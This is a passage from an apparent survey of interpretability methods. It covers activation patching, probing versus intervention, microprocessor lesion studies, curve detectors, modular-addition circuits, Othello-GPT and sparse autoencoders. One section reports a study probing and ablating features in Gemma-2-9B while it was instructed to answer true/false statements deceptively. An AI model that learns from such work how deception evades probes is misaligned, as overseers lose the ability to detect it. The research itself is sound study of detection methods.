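Removal can leave a layer in a state that no real input produces, as setting h1 to zero did in the toy network. Activation patching reduces this risk by replacing activations with others that the network has itself produced. Run the network on a source image and a target image, choose a layer and a position i, and continue the target run with

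h_target(i) ← h_source(i),

leaving every other position as it was. If the answer moves towards the one for the source image, the copied activations influence it.

Huang and Chang did this at every layer of their counting network. The network has activations for each patch of the image and for a summary token, an extra position from which it computes the final answer. One of their image pairs showed a square with a rectangle (two shapes) and the same square alone (one shape).

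In the early layers, copying the rectangle's activations into the empty place in the other image changed the answer from 1 to 2, as expected. In the middle layers, where the probes did poorly, copying the square's activations was enough to change the answer, even though both images contain the square in the same place. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary token with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying that token's activations affected the answer only in the final layers.

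A mismatch in either direction can have an ordinary explanation. A probe may decode information at a position that later layers no longer read or are about to overwrite. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers the summary token is still receiving information from the patches. If so, the network would correct a copied summary token, and the lack of any effect would not mean that the count in it was useless. The network might have worked out the count again from the patches, much as spare units had compensated for ablated ones in image networks.

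A probe can also fail at a position that matters to the network's answer, because the probe reads one position at a time while the network combines many. Suppose a network adds a number stored at one position to a number stored at another. If the numbers are 2 and 1, the answer is 3, and replacing the 2 with a 3 changes the answer to 4. The first position affects the answer, but a probe that reads only that position cannot predict the total. Ravichander and colleagues had suggested that a negative probing result can mean more than a positive one, and cases like this make that doubtful.

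Huang and Chang found roughly the same pattern in 20 pairs of images. Copying the rectangle from an image with three shapes into one where it stood alone gave an answer of 2 instead of 3, so the middle layers seem to hold only imprecise information about the total. The low probe scores may also be partly due to a lack of data. The probes were trained on 750 images and tested on 250, and each position has 768 activations. A linear probe with that many inputs can fit almost any labels on 750 examples, so it may fail on new images even when the information is there.

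### Taking a truth probe apart

The interventions so far treat a probe's direction as a single thing. *Decodability is Not Causality* breaks one up. The model was Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, under instructions to answer "True" or "False" deceptively to statements of fact. A linear probe on its activations could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activations as a sum of directions d₁, d₂, … from a dictionary of 16,384, each multiplied by an activation fᵢ. They then ranked these features in two ways:

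- by |w · dᵢ|, which measures how closely the feature's direction matches the probe's weights w;
- by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to a small change in fᵢ.

Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are only weakly related.

Next, they removed groups of features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activations, and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing features near the top of both rankings flipped 13 per cent of answers for a group of 16 and 27 per cent for a group of 54. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. But the probe's reading shifted about five times as much when they removed the probe-only features as when they removed the shared ones. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so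 the flips were not a sign of general breakdown.

Removing the whole direction found by the probe flipped 18 per cent of answers, so the direction itself was not the problem. The mistake was to judge features by their probe weight alone, which Sanger's contribution analysis had been designed to avoid. Removing 16 features chosen by weight and activation together flipped 17.6 per cent. Sensitivity alone was no better a guide than probe weight, as removing the 16 features ranked highest by sensitivity flipped only 5 per cent.

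The weights of a probe can also be partly arbitrary. The researchers trained a second kind of probe with different penalties on large weights. Its accuracy on the training data stayed between 98 and 100 per cent, but its 30 most important features under the strongest penalty had almost no overlap with its top 30 without a penalty. They left this probe out of the main analysis because the features it relied on varied with the penalty.

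This is mainly a result about one model, one layer and one task, and it depends on a sparse autoencoder that reproduces the activations only approximately. The contrast was also weaker when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half: removing shared features flipped 12 per cent of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5 per cent. Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The features push the model towards saying "True", but this falls short of explaining how it deceives.

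### Differences between models and over training

A decodable property can affect the output more in one model than in another. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested four models for directions that link a concept to the broader category it belongs to. The links were linearly decodable in all four. The directions also had a fairly strong influence on which words two Llama models predicted, but they often had little influence in Qwen3 14B.

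Whether a network uses the information a probe finds can differ between parts of the same model. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, they took the direction from the average activation for images to the average for text and removed it from a single layer while the model worked on purely verbal tasks. Accuracy fell by 27.6 points at following directions on an imagined grid but rose by 5.6 on logical expressions. In a wider block of layers, none of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. Another model, BAGEL, has separate pathways for generating and understanding images. Probes could decode spatial information in the understanding pathway, but removing it there did not specifically harm spatial reasoning, whereas removing a single direction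 from the generation pathway did.

A property may also become decodable long before it affects the output. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six sizes of the Pythia language model on four kinds of task at eight stages of training. By the first stage, after 1,000 training steps, a linear probe could read the correct answer almost perfectly in every size. The models' own outputs reached similar accuracy much later, if at all. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing them in random directions. It made the answers worse in four others, all early in training, and better in one. The one improvement may be luck, since about two of the 48 combinations should cross the study's threshold by chance.

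A probe probably scores this high on a barely trained network because of what the input contains, as probes did on the untrained networks in earlier studies. That would explain why the push had no effect at first, but not why it still had none at the end of training, when some of the models answered well. Xun pushed at only one layer at a time, and always along the probe's direction. Stronger pushes in that direction worked no better, so a model that does use the answer at that layer may use a different direction.

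## 2017 to 2025: why known features leave the algorithm open

An intervention can show that a network uses a property, as removing the subject's grammatical number from BERT did, but many different procedures can use the same property. To see why, we can split a network into two stages. The earlier layers turn an input x into activations h = f(x), and the later layers turn those activations into an output y = g(h). The argument then has four steps.

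1. A probe's score depends on nothing in the network except the layer's activations, so if two networks produce the same h for every input, every probe on that layer, linear or not, gets the same score in both.
2. The two networks can still differ in g, as the three toy networks with the same hidden layer do.
3. They can also differ in how they arrive at h. Suppose the layer contains the number of active inputs out of four. One network might add all four in a single step, while another adds them in pairs and then adds the two subtotals.
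4. So no probe result on that layer, however good, can tell these networks apart.

Probing every layer would help tell the two counting networks apart, because only one has a layer that keeps the subtotals but not the individual inputs. But a complete record of every activation may still not determine which steps a network uses. Suppose two units, a and b, always have the same activation, and a unit in the next layer copies it. That unit could take its value from a, from b, or half from each, and every activation would be the same in all three cases. Setting a to zero distinguishes them, because the copy then falls to zero, stays the same, or halves, respectively.

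Interventions can also fail to show which algorithm a network uses. Changing the total from 2 to 3 has the same effect in both counting networks, because they differ only in how they compute the total. A researcher would correctly conclude that both networks use the total, but wouldn't learn how either one computes it.

Researchers could still work out the algorithm, because they also have the weights, which determine every step of the computation. But it is hard to describe what thousands or billions of weights do together in terms a person can follow.

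### Neuroscience methods on a machine with known workings

A method for finding algorithms is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulated chip to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

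Engineers understand this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The part that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much of this description their methods would recover.

They began with tuning curves, which plot how strongly a neuron responds to different values of some property. For each transistor, they plotted how often it switched on against the brightness of the pixel the game had most recently displayed. A few transistors switched on much more often at a certain brightness. But the researchers knew from the chip's design that none of the five transistors they presented was directly related to pixel brightness. The patterns probably reflected differences between stages of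 the game.

Next they disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. About 45 per cent of these lesions had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 186 stopped exactly one. The transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, which are not specific to any game, but a researcher who had only the lesion results might conclude that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. The lesions correctly identified transistors that a game needed, but did not show what those transistors did.

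The analysis closest to probing was also the most successful. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose was known. Some components closely followed the clock that times the chip's operations, and another followed the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. The processor depends on both signals, but someone who had found them would still not know how the chip adds two numbers.

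The researchers also had a complete wiring diagram of the chip, which made the simulation possible, but they had no method for inferring the functions from the connections. An algorithm that sorted the transistors by their connections found several types, although the chip has only one physical type.

Unlike a brain or a trained network, the processor was designed by people, and it has little of the redundancy that let large networks survive the loss of single units. The researchers also recorded only the first ten seconds of each game. They accept that generalising from the chip requires care, but they see no reason to expect their methods to work better on brains. They suggest that lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled which instruction the processor was executing. It would also have helped to know in advance that processors contain adders, because then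 they could have looked for one.

### Reading a curve detector from its weights

Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI took a different approach in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that ran from March 2020 to April 2021. Their aim in the first article was to "understand the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" (quoted in Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024, *Mechanistic?*). One of the main examples was a family of units in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each unit responds to curved lines at a particular orientation.

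The weights of a deep unit mean little until one knows what the units feeding it respond to, so Olah and colleagues worked through the layers in order, first identifying earlier units that respond to edges, short lines and rough curves. They then examined the weights from those units to the curve detectors. In a convolutional network, each connection is a small map with one weight for each relative position, so one can see the positions at which each earlier feature affects a curve detector.

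In the maps, a curve detector has positive weights from line and curve units at the places where their preferred orientation follows the arc, and negative weights from units that prefer a conflicting orientation. Detectors for other orientations have roughly the same weights, rotated. These weights amount to an algorithm that checks whether a short segment runs in the right direction at each point along a possible arc, adds up the evidence for the arc, and subtracts the evidence against it.

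To test their reading, the researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that it built curves out of edges and lines in this way. Nick Cammarata and colleagues described the reconstruction in detail in 2021. The handmade units responded much as the learned ones did, though they should have failed if the description had left out an essential step. This result proves only that the described steps are enough to detect curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 takes those steps comes from its own weights. The example also covers only one small part of the network, where the units were unusually easy to describe.

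Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for this kind of work. He wanted to distinguish it from saliency maps, which were then the dominant way of explaining image networks. A simple saliency map gives each pixel xᵢ the brightness

|∂s/∂xᵢ|,

where s is the network's score for a class, so the bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most. The map indicates which part of the photograph matters but not what happens between the pixels and the score. By 2020 several studies had also cast doubt on how reliable such maps were. The contrast was not with probing, which was mainly a method of language research. As Saphra and Wiegreffe relate, Olah has confirmed more than once that saliency was what he had in mind.

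### Adding numbers by turning them into angles

The most thoroughly studied case is a network that learned addition modulo p, which means adding two numbers and subtracting p if the result is p or more. Clocks work this way with p = 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the same kind of network as BERT, to add modulo 113. It had one layer of attention followed by 512 hidden units, and it learned from 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised these pairs but failed on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get the others right too, a delayed kind of learning known as grokking.

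The table that turns each number into activations had a striking structure. It placed the numbers around circles, with number a at the point

(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/113.

The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far around the circle one moves from each number to the next. The network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. From these circles Nanda and colleagues worked out the remaining steps. The network combines the positions of a and b by means of the identities

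cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb),

which give the position of the sum on the circle. For each possible answer c, it then computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc).

This is 1 if c is the correct answer and smaller otherwise. With one frequency the margin is tiny, because the highest-scoring wrong answer gets cos(2π/113), or 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for its five frequencies. The highest-scoring wrong answers differ between frequencies, so only the correct answer scores 1 on all of them.

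Much of the evidence came from the weights. Ten directions in activation space account for nearly all of the weights from the 512 hidden units to the 113 outputs, with one direction for the cosine and one for the sine at each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues projected the hidden activations onto these directions, they got the cosines and sines of w(a + b), which explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation. A linear probe might have found the same quantities, but it could have used different directions from the network. These directions came from the network's outgoing weights, as Bullinaria's best ones had, so they were the ones the network used.

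Interventions supported the account. Keeping only the ten directions halved the network's already tiny loss. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs did significant damage, while removing any other frequency did none. When the researchers replaced the activations of 433 hidden units with simple formulas in the cosines and sines of a single frequency, the network made no additional mistakes.

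Knowing the algorithm also let them track how much the network's performance on its training pairs depended on the five frequencies. This dependence grew between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on new pairs was still poor. The circuit had formed well before the apparently sudden improvement on new pairs, although the network's answers did not reveal this.

All this took a great deal of manual work on one small network and one task. Nanda and colleagues wrote that larger models would require automated methods.

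### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that the circles alone do not determine how a network adds. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy and placed the numbers on circles. A probe for a number's position on a circle would do equally well on either network. Both networks use that position, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they use it in different ways.

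They named the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had described the Clock, because it adds angles as the hand of a clock does. Its output for answer c at one frequency is

Q_Clock = cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Clock has to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Ordinary attention makes this possible, because the weights it gives to different positions themselves depend on the input. With fixed attention, the network can only add the two points together, or equivalently average them. The average is

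½ (cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

So the midpoint lies in the direction of half the summed angle, or directly opposite if the first factor is negative. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. To get from half the angle to the whole angle, the network can use absolute values, which are easy to build from the usual hidden units because |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). Write t for w(a + b)/2 and r for the distance. The size of the midpoint's first coordinate minus the size of its second is

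r · (|cos t| − |sin t|) ≈ r · cos(2t) = r · cos(w(a + b)).

The approximation is exact when t is a multiple of 45 degrees and fairly close in between. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives r · sin(w(a + b)). Multiplying these two results by cos(wc) and sin(wc) and adding them, as the Clock does in its last step, gives

Q_Pizza ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The algorithm is called Pizza because the midpoints of input pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so each answer has a pair of opposite slices of the disc.

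An ordinary clock face, with 12 as 0, shows the difference. The numbers 1 and 3 are at 30 and 90 degrees. Their midpoint is in the direction of 2 o'clock, at 60 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock, which is the correct sum. The numbers 3 and 9 are at 90 and 270 degrees, and adding those angles gives 360 degrees, or 12 o'clock, which is the correct answer of 0. But their midpoint is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, whose sum is 10. All six pairs of opposite numbers have this same midpoint, although their sums are all different. For each of these pairs, the first factor in the Pizza formula is |cos(90°)| = 0, so every answer gets the same score.

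With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the factor still falls to about 0.03 for the worst pairs. A network can make up for this by using several circles, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on the others.

### Telling the two apart

The formulas predict different scores for the correct answer. At a single frequency, the Clock's score should not depend on the difference between the two inputs, but the Pizza's should shrink as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. The score depended strongly on the difference in the network with fixed attention, but not in the network with ordinary attention.

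Zhong and colleagues also measured how the output responds to small changes in each input's activations. In the Pizza, only the sum of the two points matters, so moving either point has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of moving a's point depends on where b's point is, and vice versa. On a scale where 1 means identical effects, the network with fixed attention scored 0.99 and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.33.

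In the most direct test, the researchers kept one circle in the input activations and removed everything else. In the network with fixed attention, accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. Its overall accuracy was 33 per cent with one circle and 91 per cent with three. The network with ordinary attention had no such drops and reached 100 per cent with three circles.

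| Circle kept in the fixed-attention network | Variation in outputs explained by the Clock formula | Explained by the Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75.4% | 99.2% |
| Second | 75.6% | 99.2% |
| Third | 75.4% | 99.3% |

The table also shows that a hypothesis about the algorithm can fit well and still be wrong. Someone who had considered only the Clock would have explained three quarters of the variation in the outputs of a network that used a different algorithm.

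When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from one pattern to the other, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others, and many used neither. Among the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only about a third arranged the numbers in circles, and the researchers left most of the other arrangements unexplained.

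### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) disputes that these are two algorithms and describes both as versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle, and the groups for several frequencies have only the right answer in common. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

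They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that run the same search but store their data differently. This is a reasonable way to count algorithms, but Zhong and colleagues had asked a finer question. Two networks can both choose an answer by combining votes from several circles and still differ in how they compute each vote. The toy network for "exactly one" raised the same issue.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, also challenged the finer distinction. They examined what the hidden units receive after attention in two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each kind. In a network that follows the Clock, all pairs with the same sum should land on the same point of a circle, whereas in one that follows the Pizza, the pairs should fill a disc. The pairs filled a disc in both networks, and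 two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation.

The researchers then trained 703 networks of each kind and recorded which pair of inputs activated each hidden unit most. In both kinds, the two numbers in that pair were usually equal or close. On a measure of the difference between distributions, the two kinds were 0.03 apart, while each was at least 0.17 from a network that receives the two numbers separately instead of adding their activations. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

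The disc is strong evidence against a pure Clock, which would produce a different shape at that stage. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of network work in the same way, since networks with similar activations can differ in what they do next. The study's measurements suggest that some difference remains. Neither of Zhong and colleagues' two scores always separated the two kinds, but the score based on small changes to the inputs still differed strongly between them on average. In the networks with ordinary attention, a few hidden units also responded directly to the sum, as in the Clock. These networks may do mostly what the Pizza does, with a little multiplication added.

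Both sides describe what a network does with whole numbers. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026), a study of the circuit that Nanda and colleagues had found, points out that the transformer need not follow the ideal formula when its input activations change continuously. An algorithm can therefore be right for every possible question and still mispredict the effect of an intervention that moves the activations to a point between those for two whole numbers.

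Finding the algorithm also depends on looking for the right features. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier procedure than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to arranging the numbers around a circle by size. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from the first to the sixth are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth power, which is 5. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent instead, they found that the network used only a few frequencies and multiplied by adding exponents.

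### What "mechanistic" means, and who was doing it already

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that probing researchers were testing causes, not only looking for correlations, before mechanistic interpretability. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues did so by pushing a language model's activations towards the right verb. Activation patching appeared in two studies of neural networks in 2020, though one popular guide credited it to a 2022 paper.

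They distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability":

- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, between its input and its output;
- any research on a network's internals, including its weights and activations;
- research by a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through concerns about the safety of AI;
- all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

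A probe without an intervention fits the second meaning but not the first. Some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude most of the early work that called itself mechanistic. It would also exclude the curve detectors, because the path from pixels to curves is only part of the path from pixels to a label for what is in the photograph.

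The third meaning depends on who did the research. The circuits approach was new in computer vision, but when its proponents turned to language models in 2021, other researchers there were already studying units, attention and causal interventions. Until mid-2023, the newcomers published much of their work on blogs and forums that the older community did not read, and members of that community complained that their methods were being reinvented. The original contrast has also faded, as gradient-based methods like those behind saliency maps have returned as tools of mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues find earlier forerunners in studies from the 1990s that extracted the states and transitions of a simple abstract machine from recurrent networks.

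This corrects the record on causal tests and explains why the community a study came from is a poor guide to the quality of its evidence. But most tests in the probing literature addressed whether a network uses a property, not how. Removing part-of-speech information from BERT, for example, did not show how BERT had used it. Hupkes's comparison of two arithmetic procedures and the work that traced grammatical number through BERT's attention came closer to addressing how. Neither recovered the steps from the weights, which was the aim of the studies of curves and modular addition.

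### Several algorithms for one network

Even tests designed to identify an algorithm may not single one out. Méloux and colleagues found the sub-networks they counted in their small XOR network by using a strategy they call "where-then-what", which first finds a part of the network that performs the task on its own and then interprets it. They also tested the opposite strategy, "what-then-where", which starts from a proposed algorithm and looks for its variables in the activations.

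This second strategy uses activation patching in a more demanding way. Suppose the proposed algorithm for XOR first computes whether at least one input is on. The researcher runs the algorithm on two inputs, copies the value of that variable from one run into the other, and notes the new output. She then makes the corresponding swap in the network units that are supposed to hold the variable. The score is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A perfect score means the algorithm correctly predicted the result of every swap, which no probe score can establish.

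Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms, and each achieved perfect scores at several locations in the same network. XOR can be broken down in many ways, such as "at least one and not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". So even when researchers have tried every possible swap and intervening on a feature gives the predicted result, more than one account of the steps can still fit.

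Their networks were so small that every explanation could be checked. A larger task can rule out some explanations, but a larger network also has far more places to look, and there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. A researcher who tests one algorithm and gets a high score cannot tell how many others would have scored as high.

Méloux and colleagues do not conclude that the search is pointless. Philosophers of science have long accepted that one system can have several good explanations if these serve different purposes or describe it at different levels. The explanations in this study compete more directly, because they have the same purpose and level of detail but give different accounts of what happens inside the network. Researchers could respond by adopting stricter criteria or requiring several independent kinds of evidence. The work on modular addition had evidence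 from weights, activations, ablations and the pattern of errors. This evidence leaves little doubt that many of the networks place numbers on circles and add up scores from several frequencies, but researchers still disagree about how the networks combine two points on a circle.

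## 2022 to 2026: probes in large language models

Modular addition is simple enough that researchers could derive an algorithm from trigonometry and check it against the weights. Most of what a language model does has no such formula. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, chose a task of intermediate difficulty, the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter several parts of the board.

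Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers, built like a large language model but with only 25 million weights. Li and colleagues trained it to continue lists of Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and the input contained no information about the board, which squares were neighbours or what colour a disc was. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To rule out memorising, the researchers trained another copy without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

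### Reading a board from a list of moves

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. These are the error rates at the best layer for each probe:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
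| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

A nonlinear probe can do some of the computation itself, but on the untrained network its error was barely lower than the linear probe's. Its low error on the trained networks must therefore come mostly from what training added to the activations.

To find out whether the network used the board, the researchers changed one square at a time. They adjusted the activations to reduce the probe's error, as Giulianelli had done with verbs, but measured that error against the altered board. They had to repeat the change in several successive layers, because the next layer also received information from earlier moves and tended to restore the original disc.

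They compared the altered board's N legal moves with the network's N most probable moves, and counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The intervention reduced these errors from 2.68 per board to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. An accidental effect would be very unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves for a thousand different boards, even though a push along a probe's direction can change a network's output for the wrong reason, as the toy network for "both" showed.

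### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this conclusion depended on how the discs were labelled. Labelling each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than by colour, raised the accuracy of the best linear probe from 75 to 99.6 per cent.

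The difference comes down to XOR. Write s = +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Write t = +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is then

c = s · t.

A weighted sum of s and t cannot give their product, for the same reason that a single unit cannot compute XOR. Because c equals s on black's turns and −s on white's, probe weights that work for one player fail for the other. The nonlinear probe could compute the product, so it correctly showed that the information was there. The information appeared to be encoded nonlinearly because the researchers had probed for c rather than s.

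In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the natural labels. The rules are the same for both players, so finding legal moves requires knowing which discs belong to the current player, but not their colour. Some of the network's attention heads (components that each collect information from other positions) attend only to every second move, which also fits these labels.

Linear directions also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per board. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

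Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear probes work well on transformers because the parts of a transformer mostly exchange information through weighted sums, which forces the features they exchange into linear form. They tested this by replacing the usual linear last step of a small transformer with a nonlinear one and training the network to divide modulo 97. In one run the network answered about 95 per cent of new problems correctly, but a linear probe on its activations got only about 20 per cent right. In other runs the network arranged the numbers in circles, and the linear probe succeeded. A linear probe may therefore score low simply because the next part of the network doesn't need the information in linear form.

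*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) showed that one can build the Othello probe directions from a vector for each square, a vector for each colour and a matrix that combines them. Even for Othello, then, a list of separate directions may not be the best description. The linear probes had found the individual directions but not their shared structure.

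### How the network works out the board

It is fairly clear how the network identifies empty squares. A square outside the centre is empty until its symbol appears in the list of moves, so the network only has to check the list. Nanda and colleagues followed the weights from each move's symbol through the first layer's attention heads and compared the result with the probe's "empty" direction. The average similarity was −0.86, where −1 means exactly opposite, so the heads mark each played square as not empty. A probe could tell empty squares from full ones 76.8 per cent of the time before this step and 98.9 per cent after it.

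Colours are harder because a transformer cannot carry a finished board from one move to the next and update it, as a person would. Each layer can use only what lower layers have computed for earlier moves, and this model has eight layers for up to 60 moves.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, proposed that the network instead combines many local rules, each right most of the time. For example, when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is wrong if B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct it.

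The same researchers found rules for the second step, from the board to the legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, such as a row of the opponent's discs with one's own at the end. In layers 4 to 6, single units detected 75.2 per cent of these patterns almost perfectly. Removing the units for a pattern in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of only 1.5 percentage points, but hardly affected other moves. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network had also learned a more compact algorithm.

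In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search. For each unit they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts the unit's activation. The trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 units examined in layer 5. The researchers then removed the units whose trees matched a particular pattern. Outside the middle of the board, this reduced the probability of the corresponding move to almost zero in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.76 per cent when a different pattern made the same move legal. The tenfold difference is good evidence that the units do what their trees describe. But the network still gave the move substantial probability in most cases, so Singh and colleagues concluded that they were missing other mechanisms.

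A test of the rules for flipping discs was less successful. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, based on a bachelor's thesis, first describes how attention copies each disc's colour from earlier moves, with more weight on recent moves and on those that flipped the disc. This simple account matched the attention layers' real output for 81.8 per cent of discs. The paper next tests whether single units then flip the right discs. With only the units that matched the relevant rule left active, the network flipped discs no more accurately than with all such units disabled, except in late layers where many units matched. The thesis tested one narrow family of rules, so this is only mild evidence against local rules in general.

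From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network does not always work out the board first. Changing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, so it may use a shortcut to find legal moves as well as working them out from the board. A shortcut could work late in the game because most of the few remaining empty squares are legal moves.

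How a network represents the board also depends on its training data. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a result by Vafa and colleagues on the network trained on championship games. That network can predict different moves for the same board when the players reached it through different moves, and it produces mostly invalid games if even a small share of its moves are replaced with other legal ones. The network trained on random games did not have this problem. A probe can therefore find much of the board in a network that does not treat identical boards alike.

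### Letting a second network choose the features

Nanda and colleagues succeeded because they guessed the right labels. Sparse autoencoders, which became popular in 2023, are an attempt to find features without guessing. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives the basic form. A list of activations h is approximated as

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢ · dᵢ,

where b is a constant, the dᵢ are directions from a large dictionary, and the fᵢ are the amounts of each. In the simplest version, a hidden layer computes each amount as fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + cᵢ), where the weights eᵢ and constant cᵢ are learned. Training looks for the dictionary and weights that minimise

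‖h − b − Σ fᵢ · dᵢ‖² + λ · (number of fᵢ above zero).

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Because the number of directions used changes in jumps, many versions replace it with the sum of the fᵢ, which is easier to minimise.

Suppose a layer has two units but represents three properties, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The directions add up to zero, so the activations (−0.5, 0.87) could mean the second property alone at strength 1, or the first at strength 1, the second at strength 2 and the third at strength 1. The penalty favours the first reading because it uses only one direction. If the properties rarely occur together, this reading is usually correct.

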